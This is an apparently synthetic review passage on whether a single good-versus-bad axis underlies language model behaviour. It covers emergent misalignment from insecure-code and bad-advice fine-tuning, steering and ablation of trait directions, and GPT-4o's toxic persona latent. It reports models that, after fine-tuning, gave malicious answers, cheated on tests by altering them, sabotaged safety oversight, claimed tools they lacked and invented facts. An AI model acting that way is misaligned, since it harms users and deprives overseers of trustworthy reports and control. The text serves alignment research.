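# Evidence for a Dominant Good-versus-Bad Axis in Language Model Dispositions

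## What a single good-versus-bad axis would mean and how it could be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may flatter the user, state falsehoods, recommend something illegal or express a wish to harm people. Several findings since 2025 suggest that these faults are connected, rather than each having its own cause in the training data and its own remedy. In the best-known finding, emergent misalignment, developers train a model only to write insecure code, and it then gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Such results raise the possibility that a model's dispositions lie largely along one line from good to bad, and that training shifts the whole model along it.

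If a single good-versus-bad axis dominates a model's dispositions, alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) would be easier than many researchers feared, because good behavior taught where developers can check it would tend to spread to situations where they can't. For the same reason, a small amount of bad training data could do wide damage. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a sceptical page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the correlation as good news, "albeit a minor one", because the direction a model has learned for goodness may diverge from real goodness, and a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it.

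### Activations, fine-tuning and personas

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It processes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activation. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward an organisation's values, explains that each layer reads from this running list and writes to it, so editing the list changes what the model does. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Much research on model internals rests on the assumption that some directions in that space correspond to traits or concepts.

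Developers first pre-train a model to predict a large body of text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns text into activations.

Personas offer one explanation of why a narrow dataset could have broad effects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting novels, speeches and forum threads requires a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To forecast the effect of a training example, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" A person who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more malicious elsewhere. When the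 user's prompt requests insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of bad character, and the broad misalignment does not appear.

This is a reason to expect bad traits to occur together, but not yet a reason to expect a single axis, because there are many kinds of bad character. Flattery, for example, fits a con man but not a bully. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a feature for a toxic persona in OpenAI's GPT-4o and several features for sarcastic personas.

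### The arithmetic of directions

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two malicious responses have activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average (4, 5). Two harmless responses have (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The mean-difference direction is one average minus the other:

v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The position of any activation h along this direction is the dot product h·v̂. For h = (2, 1), that is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This is closer to the harmless average of 1.4 than to the malicious average of 6.4, so the activation looks harmless.

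*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of the method, with a single pair of contrasting prompts such as "love" and "hate". Researchers now usually average over many responses. Either way, the subtraction captures everything that differs between the two sets, so if the malicious responses are also shorter, v is partly a direction for length.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs and leaves the weights alone:

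h' = h + αv

With α = 1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), and its position rises from 2 to 7. With α = −1, it becomes (−1, −3), and its position falls to −3.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Ablation sets the position on the axis to 0, which may not be a normal value. In the example, even harmless responses average 1.4, so ablation can push a model into a state it would rarely reach by itself. A gentler test replaces the position with the one from a matched, well-behaved run. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) used this test to study sycophancy.

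Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of (3, 4) with (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96, with (4, −3) it is 0, and with (−3, −4) it is −1. In several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 suggests that two directions have something in common, though they are far from identical.

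Raw cosines can also overstate the agreement between two directions, because activations vary far more along some dimensions than others and the directions may share only that background variation. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on reckless financial advice and on reckless advice about extreme sports. The raw cosine between the two directions was 0.57, but it was 0.04 after whitening, a rescaling that evens out the background variation. When they repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, the resulting directions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, so 1 is not a realistic ceiling.

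The last quantity is the share of variance in a principal component. Principal component analysis takes a table of scores or a set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most of what is left, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these components, the first one's share is

λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

If five traits each have variance 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, the first principal component has variance 3 and the other four have 0.5 each, so the first accounts for 3/5, or 60%, of the total variance. If every pair correlates at only 0.2, the first component's share is still 36%. With no correlation it is 20%, and in a small sample chance would raise it further. There is always a first component, so finding one means little until its variance is compared with that of the others.

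### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that bad traits share an axis can mean at least three things.

- **Weak version:** undesirable traits correlate positively.
- **Middle version:** one component explains far more of the variation in those traits than any other component does.
- **Strong version:** a single two-ended direction causes them all, so that moving a model one way along it makes the model worse in every respect and moving it the other way makes the model better in every respect.

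Reliable zero or negative correlations between bad traits would refute the weak version. For example, if training that made a model more malicious regularly made it less sycophantic, those two traits could not both be part of one general badness.

The middle version fails if two or more components are of similar size, which can happen even when every correlation is positive. For example, if malice and harmful advice correlate at 0.8, sycophancy and false claims also correlate at 0.8, and each trait in one pair correlates at 0.1 with each trait in the other, the component variances are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component explains 50% of the variation and the second explains 40%, so there are two kinds of badness.

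The strong version can be refuted in more ways, such as by showing that different directions produce different faults. Wang and colleagues report something close to this. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. This result counts against the strong version but doesn't refute it, because each feature could be just one part of a wider axis.

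A direction that works only one way would also refute the strong version. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models trained on small artificial tasks in which a single direction could induce misalignment but only partly undo it, a pattern it calls "easy-to-push, hard-to-reverse". Finding that each misaligned model has its own direction would also weaken the strong version. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, conclude that no general misalignment direction transfers across the emergently misaligned models they examined. That counts against a universal axis, though one direction might still govern all the bad traits inside each model.

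Support for the middle version does not carry over to the strong one, because a large first component could come from a shared cause outside the model. For example, an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers) might mark down everything in a reply once one thing in it looks bad.

### Four ways a direction can account for misbehavior

Papers describe directions that "control", "mediate" or "underlie" a behavior, and these verbs cover four separate findings:

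- steering along the direction produces the behavior;
- ablating the direction stops it;
- position along the direction predicts it;
- the direction explains much of the variance, either in activations or in measured traits.

Sometimes prediction, steering and ablation all support the same direction. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied a split between two ways of responding in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A simple classifier reading the activations before the model had written anything predicted which response would follow with 87% accuracy. Adding the corresponding direction raised the behavior from 0% to 86% of cases. Ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, though a good part of the behavior remained. A random direction of equal length had no effect.

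A direction inside a model can distinguish two kinds of cases without controlling how the model behaves in them. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a distinction from behavioral economics between gambling gains or losses that are still on paper and those already settled. A mean-difference direction built from 756 matched pairs of prompts also separated the two situations in new prompts. But steering along it barely affected how much the model chose to bet, and the median change was zero at every strength they tried, in both directions. Gambling is far from malice, but a direction that separates honest answers from deceptive ones may likewise play no part in producing the deception. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined models facing conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases raised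 the target behavior only from 0.132 to 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530.

Adding a direction can also cause misbehavior even when a given misaligned model's misbehavior doesn't depend on that direction. Drake and Eberstadt built a trait vector in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using no data from emergently misaligned models. When they added it to the ordinary instruction-tuned model, 11.5% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice misbehaved in about 21% of answers, and ablating that copy's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to about 10%. When they ablated the trait vector instead, the rate was 27.3%, no lower than before. This was a poor test because the layers where the ablation had the most effect were at the very end of the network, and they do not claim that the vector is necessary. Still, the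 success of steering with the vector gave little indication of which direction to remove.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the size of such gaps in a smaller Qwen model. For refusal, they disabled the connections that build up the refusal direction, then restored only the position along that direction. This recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal. For sycophancy, steering cut the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. But the position along the sycophancy direction explained less than a third of the difference in behavior between a run instructed to be sycophantic and one instructed not to be.

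Experiments that intervene on a direction during training, rather than in a finished model, have so far produced conflicting results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports no broad misalignment after removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, compared with 27.5% after removing random directions. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and it ended up more misaligned, at about 28% compared with 19%.

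Variance explained is the least causal of the four findings, and it depends heavily on which variation is counted in the total. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computed the main components of role vectors for hundreds of characters. Together, those components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary assistant conversations. The rest presumably reflects subject matter and wording. A direction could therefore control a model's moral behavior while explaining very little of the variation in its activations, and the largest component might track only topic.

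### Three kinds of co-variation

"Bad traits go together" can be a claim about how one model changes in training, about the directions inside one model, or about differences between many models. To test the first, researchers fine-tune a model on one fault and check whether others increase. To test the second, they extract a trait vector for each fault and compute the cosines between the vectors. To test the third, they score many models on tests of different traits and correlate the scores across models.

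The cosine between two trait directions can disagree with the correlation between the traits' scores. Let malice be the direction (1, 0) and sycophancy the direction (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A fine-tuning run that shifts activations steadily toward (2, 2) raises both traits together, so their scores correlate perfectly. This happens because the training data pushes on two separate traits at once. Something like this may explain why the financial and sports advice datasets both made the model broadly misaligned, although the whitened cosine between their directions was close to zero.

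Traits can correlate across models for reasons unrelated to the models' internal structure. A developer that spends heavily on safety training will probably reduce both deception and sycophancy, so its models will show less of each than a careless developer's. The two traits would then correlate across the industry even if, within any one model, training against sycophancy left deception unchanged or made it slightly worse.

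## Training on one bad trait and watching the others

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model about other topics, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

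Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for showing interesting behavior, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, interpret this gap as a selection effect. The lower figure is the safer guide to how far the misalignment spreads.

Two controls narrow down the cause. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough. In the second control, the model gives the same insecure code to a user who asks for it for an educational purpose, and most of the misalignment disappears. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this comparison and found that 35.8% of answers were misaligned after training on plain insecure code, against 0.6% after the educational version. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports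 that the educational models still write insecure code about as often as the others. So learning to write bad code doesn't by itself cause other faults. What the code implies about its author seems to matter more, as the persona account of Marks and colleagues predicts.

Many open models show little misalignment after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated this training on GPT-4o, which again became misaligned, and on 12 open-weight models with two random seeds each. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. One smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, behaved better after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. In the runs that produced misalignment, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so developers can often avoid it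 by stopping training early.

### Faults that spread and faults that don't

In the GPT-4o replication, every measured fault got worse. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, false answers on TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions) by 19.5, and harmful completions on a general benchmark of 240 prompts by 13.4. In the open models, the faults often appeared separately. Training on insecure code did significant damage in 15 of about 25 runs: eight models became only less truthful, two became only more misaligned, and five became both. If the two faults were unrelated, they would have coincided by chance in three or four runs at these rates. Five is only slightly more, but with so few runs a real link could easily go unnoticed.

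Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code had. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money fast, and a model trained on wrong car advice starts its list with bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

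But the models misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and less likely to get facts wrong. Those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong data gave fewer illegal recommendations and absurd answers than those trained on obviously wrong data.

The faults separated most clearly after training on reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens those that a grader scores highly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by altering the tests a program must pass. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of such cheating. They also examined a reasoning model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because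 its grader did not detect the cheating. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time.

Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which counts answers that show malicious intent to harm or control people or that promote illegal or unethical acts. But both more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety oversight when it interfered with a goal. GPT-4o, but not o3-mini, also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

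Deception rose here while malice stayed flat, which seems to count against a single axis but could be consistent with one if the tests differ in sensitivity. A small push toward bad behavior might be enough to make a model state a falsehood about a tool but far too little to make it praise bank robbery. The toxic persona feature became somewhat more active in the cheating GPT-4o, which fits a small push. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need a second dataset that raises malice but not deception. Two of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs suggest this can happen, since the models became misaligned but no less truthful. However, two runs are few, and a drop in truthfulness may have narrowly missed statistical significance.

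In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning in environments they could hack. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the other misbehaviour, since there is no reason for gradual degradation from long training to appear at that point. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by using prompts that invited cheating during training, much as the educational framing does for insecure code.

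### Training on sycophancy or hallucination alone

Insecure code and bad advice are poor tests of whether one trait drags others along, because each contains several faults at once. A better test trains on a single named trait and scores the others separately. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, including one of sycophantic answers and one of hallucinated answers. They then scored eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Their measure of change is

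Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of answers before training and 80% after, then Δ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The test questions excluded topics that the training data covered, and 12 of the 13 datasets had a control model trained on good answers to the same prompts. The average Δ was 0.233 for the bad datasets and −0.023 for the controls.

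Training on sycophancy raised the other behaviors by 0.33 on average, and training on hallucination raised them by 0.31. Some of this is hardly spillover. A model trained to make things up will also do worse on a deception test, because both involve stating falsehoods. But each average covers five behaviors, so deception could have contributed only 0.2, even at its maximum of 1. At least one of the other four (discrimination, abuse, dangerous content and hostility to humanity) must also have risen.

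The five do not include the most interesting pair, the effect of sycophancy training on hallucination and the reverse. Both datasets covered so many topics that too few test questions remained to measure either effect. A third dataset, labelled "evil", had the same problem, so its effect on sycophancy is also unknown.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Fine-tuning models on two sycophancy datasets raised misalignment by less than 5 percentage points on tests of truthfulness, harmful compliance and deception, and on open-ended questions. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on sycophancy gave misaligned answers 17% of the time on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The two studies used different models and different data, and either difference could explain the gap. The data could matter because agreeing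 with a user's politics, for instance, is a milder fault than confirming a user's dangerous mistake, and is weaker evidence of bad character.

Training on insecure code is perhaps the closest to training on deception alone, since the model hides the flaw from the user, and deception was the fault that increased most in Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o. Training for a trait that isn't bad can also strengthen a bad one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic.

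| Trained on | What rose | What did not rise, or has no measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4o | Deception, false answers, harmful completions | No exception on six benchmarks | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Insecure code, eight open models | Discrimination (0.18) | Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions (0%) | Domingues and colleagues |
| Wrong mathematics | Deception (0.31) | Misaligned answers to the same eight questions (0%) | Domingues and colleagues |
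| Reward hacking, GPT-4o | Deception about tools, sabotage of oversight, hallucination | Open malice (0%) | Wang and colleagues |
| Reward hacking, o3-mini | Deception about tools, sabotage of oversight | Open malice (0%), hallucination | Wang and colleagues |
| Sycophancy, eight open models | Average of five other behaviors (0.33) | Hallucination: no usable measurement | Domingues and colleagues |
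| Sycophancy, GPT-OSS and Qwen models | Nothing by 5 points or more | Truthfulness, harmful compliance, deception, open-ended questions | *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* |
| Hallucination, eight open models | Average of five other behaviors (0.31) | Sycophancy: no usable measurement | Domingues and colleagues |
| Warmth and empathy | Sycophancy, unreliability | | *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* |

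Most studies summarize misalignment with one number, the share of bad answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this number accounts for about 60% of the overall variation in the eight behaviors across their 104 fine-tuned models. The figure is 79% for hostility to humanity and 76% for abuse, but only 43% for sycophancy and 28% for deception. The behaviors therefore share a large component, and overt nastiness is more closely tied to it than dishonesty is.

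Part of that shared component is unrelated to goodness or badness, because some models change more than others under any fine-tuning. Ministral 3 14B got worse on everything, by 0.565 on average, and also lost 6.7 points of general capability. Qwen3.8 27B changed by 0.001, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture. Pooling results from two models that differ this much is enough to make all the bad behaviors correlate.

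Deception also rose by itself. In Gemma 4 31B it went up by 0.425, while no other behavior rose by more than 0.066. The measurement is too weak for this to be strong evidence of a separate trait. Before fine-tuning, 70% of the model's answers already counted as deceptive, so the 0.425 rise amounts to only about 12 percentage points. Deception is also one of the behaviors on which the LLM judges agreed least with a human rater.

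### Training good behavior

If one axis runs from bad to good, the effects of training on good behavior should spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They described 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. For each trait, a language model generated realistic conversations in 12 domains, from medicine to games, along with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the training mix. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

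On held-out conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The team then ran 53 evaluations, most of them built by other people for other purposes, covering deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health. The trained model beat the baseline on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were significant.

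In a stricter version of the experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its largest reported gain was on programming tasks with no honest solution, where its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its gain on a general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, was not significant. Another model, trained on everything except health and science, improved on health evaluations.

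The conversations alone did not cause the improvement. The team trained another model on the same 5% but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. So good behavior spreads only if it is specifically rewarded, just as training on vulnerable code spreads misalignment only when the user has not asked for such code.

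The result is harder to interpret because the model refused more prompts, and a model that refuses more often will do better on many safety tests even if it has not become more honest or caring. The share of prompts refused rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The largest increase, from 7% to 40%, was on an evaluation about users who depend on the model emotionally.

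To check for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. The average gain was about 0.20 on the seven evaluations of traits that the training had directly rewarded, and about 0.06 on the other 13. The trained model did 0.003 worse on deception in written reasoning and only 0.002 better on scheming. Refusing may be the right response to a prompt that invites scheming, so gains that come from refusing are not necessarily fake. But they give little reason to think that the model becomes less deceptive when it does answer.

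Greater competence could also explain some of the gains, because the trained model did better on graduate-level science questions and software engineering too. The training also rewarded many good traits together. Even the health-only version shows only that good behavior carries over from one subject to another, not that training a model to be honest also makes it fairer. Testing that would require rewarding a single good trait and measuring the rest, as Domingues and colleagues did with sycophancy.

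Another experiment suggests that the link between faults can weaken. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had gone through the beneficial training and one from before any of this reinforcement learning. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, dropped by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. Scores on a set of general alignment questions dropped by 0.07 for the model with beneficial training and 0.46 for the other, so the fault spread widely only in the model without it. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, the protection may come from long training of any kind.

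### Whether misalignment and recovery are robust

Wang and colleagues found that a misaligned model can recover very quickly. They took GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers nearly vanished. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned. If so little good data from an unrelated field can undo the damage, the model might be moving back along a single good-versus-bad axis.

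Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound financial advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of sound advice reversed this, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. Taken at face value, these results mean that a small amount of good data both removed the misalignment and prevented its return.

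Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The apparent moral change may have been partly a change in the length of the model's answers.

The criticism applies more to recovery than to misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues did reproduce. It is also based on one model and doesn't directly overturn the GPT-4o result, though that result would be more convincing with a length-matched repeat. The matched controls that Domingues and colleagues used don't fully resolve the question either, because the good and bad answers share the same prompts but can still differ in length or tone.

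Rao and colleagues also tested the model on a standard set of openly harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, although the same model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. If badness were a single axis, we would expect misaligned answers to both.

### Other reasons for faults to rise together

Suppose that a single axis did explain all the spillover within a model. Each dataset would push the model along it by some amount s, and each trait would respond with its own fixed sensitivity w, so that roughly

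change in a trait = w × s

A stronger dataset would then raise every trait in the same proportions, at least until some rates reach their maximum. If one dataset raised malice by 0.1 and deception by 0.2, another that raised malice by 0.3 should raise deception by about 0.6. The proportions clearly vary across models. Fine-tuning raised deception by 0.58 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.64 in Ministral 3 14B, but it raised sycophancy by 0.005 in Gemma and 0.44 in Ministral. This doesn't refute an axis within each model, because the sensitivities could differ from model to model. However, Wang and colleagues got different profiles by training a single model, GPT-4o, on different data, and that is harder to reconcile with such an axis.

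Even fixed proportions would not prove that an axis exists, because one dataset can train several separate traits at once. A wrong answer about medication, for example, is false, dangerous and overconfident. The reinforcement-learning runs of Wang and colleagues are some evidence that this is not the full explanation. In those runs, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded only for being wrong, and it still became broadly misaligned.

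Prompts can also make faults occur together. The educational models in *Conditional misalignment* gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions only 0.6% of the time, but the rate rose to 7.3% when the prompt had an educational framing like the one in their training data, and it reached 25.2% on a question about ruling the world. *Inoculation Prompting* restored some misalignment with a short system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class, which did not ask for any bad behavior. Such a model has learned to behave badly in a certain setting, so it has no single position between good and bad, and any two faults tested in that setting will appear to be linked.

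If training shifts the Assistant toward a persona, the faults that belong to that persona should rise together. If training on sycophancy makes the Assistant more like a con man, lying should rise along with flattery, but open cruelty may not. Training on obviously wrong answers might instead bring out a prankster, which would fit the absurd and illegal suggestions that Wang and colleagues saw. If only a few personas are involved, the result could easily look like an axis, because most villains in fiction are bad in several ways and a test that averages over them would find a general badness. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at what fine-tuning changes inside the model.

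## The toxic persona feature found in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for that change in GPT-4o by model diffing, which compares a model's activations before and after training. They found ten directions that can each make the ordinary model misaligned. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, is a good candidate for the bad end of a single axis. The other nine, and a later search for directions that restore good behavior, make it doubtful that one axis is enough.

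### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Activations are hard to interpret directly because fine-tuning changes thousands of numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a latent, and its coefficient a measures how active the latent is on that token. Wang and colleagues' dictionary had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active on any one token. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the pre-trained version that OpenAI later turned into an assistant, so the dictionary covers concepts the model learned from pre-training text.

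Their search had four steps:

1. They ran the original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same 44 questions, averaged each latent's activity over the text, and subtracted one average from the other.
2. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents that rose most. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
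3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and took the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment.

None of the nine latents that rose more than latent #10 made the final ten, but latent #573 did. So the latents that bad advice raises most in GPT-4o are not the ones that best produce malicious answers.

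### What latent #10 does

When Wang and colleagues added latent #10 to the ordinary GPT-4o, it became misaligned. One of its answers was a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people. When they subtracted the latent from the misaligned models, misalignment fell. Adding or subtracting the other nine latents had the same effects, but weaker.

The researchers interpreted the latents only after choosing them, so the name "toxic persona" played no part in the selection. In pre-training documents, latent #10 is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and on passages that users have flagged as offensive.

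Latent #10 responds to jailbreaks, but it looks more like a feature for a type of speaker than for harmful requests in general. To check this, Wang and colleagues sorted a large set of jailbreaks by whether they told the model to play an unrestrained character. If we pick one jailbreak of each kind at random, latent #10 is more active on the one with a character 93% of the time.

The increase in latent #10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among those trained on synthetic advice and code. The latent rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misalignment didn't appear until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This again fits the idea that bad data gradually pushes a model along one axis, and that open malice appears only past some point.

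It is less clear why wrong advice about cars would make a toxic character more active, but the character may help the model predict that advice. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the original model with latent #10 and measuring how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Prediction improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good ones. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction, so fine-tuning on bad advice should directly favor turning this latent up.

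Latent #10 does not track misalignment perfectly. After Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on good health advice, it gave almost no misaligned answers, but latent #10 had not returned to its original level. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, and some of these models gave misaligned answers without much rise in latent #10. This is probably a different problem, because those models were also incoherent, and good and bad human data had similar effects. Among the models below the team's incoherence limit, misalignment was under 1%.

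### Ten latents and several kinds of misbehavior

Four of the ten latents are most active on some form of sarcasm: sarcastic bad advice, satire in reported speech, sarcastic remarks in fiction, and mock instructions on what not to do. Others respond to understatement, scathing reviews, conflict in fan fiction and first-person narrative.

Wang and colleagues found that the ten latents were significantly more similar to each other than random latents are, but not equivalent. If all ten were versions of one good-versus-bad direction, their cosine similarities should be close to 1. The four sarcasm latents were the most similar, which suggests at least two groups.

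Some of the similarity results from how the latents were chosen. If one direction raises the misalignment score most efficiently, latents chosen for raising that score will each tend to have a positive cosine with that direction. If that cosine is 0.5 for every latent and the latents have nothing else in common, any two of them will have a cosine of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

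The team used the same 44 questions to rank, select and measure the latents, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. The score used to choose them also counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. A latent that made GPT-4o flatter users or invent facts without malice would have dropped out at the third step, so the search could not have shown whether all faults share a direction.

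Wang and colleagues tested the ten latents on a wider set of 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehavior. Each latent had its own profile. For example, the toxic persona latent was associated with illegal recommendations, and the satire latent with factual errors. They then ran the same tests on the models trained on bad data, and no model's profile matched that of any single latent.

The mixture of active latents varied with the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice made the latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction more active, while training on subtly wrong advice made the latent for understatement more active. These differences partly predict behavior. Of these latents, the one for sarcasm in fiction most readily makes GPT-4o give absurd answers, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice, in which it was more active, gave more such answers.

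A new search in the copy of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on coding tests found a latent for one character deceiving another and a latent for descriptions of crimes. Adding either to the ordinary GPT-4o made it more likely to pretend to have access to tools, sabotage oversight and invent facts. Adding the toxic persona latent increased sabotage and invention but not false claims about tools, which are one of the plainest forms of deception in the study.

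Misaligned behavior can also become more frequent without spreading to new areas. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked ordinary questions about problems in their lives. Training this model on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating, raised misalignment to as much as three times that level, but mostly in the same few areas. Training it on bad advice produced misalignment in all areas. A single misalignment score would rise in every case, so it could not distinguish the general change caused by bad advice from the narrower ones.

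### Restoring the assistant

All ten latents came from the list of latents that bad advice had made more active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour, who co-wrote the earlier study, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. He added each one back to the misaligned models, again at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation.

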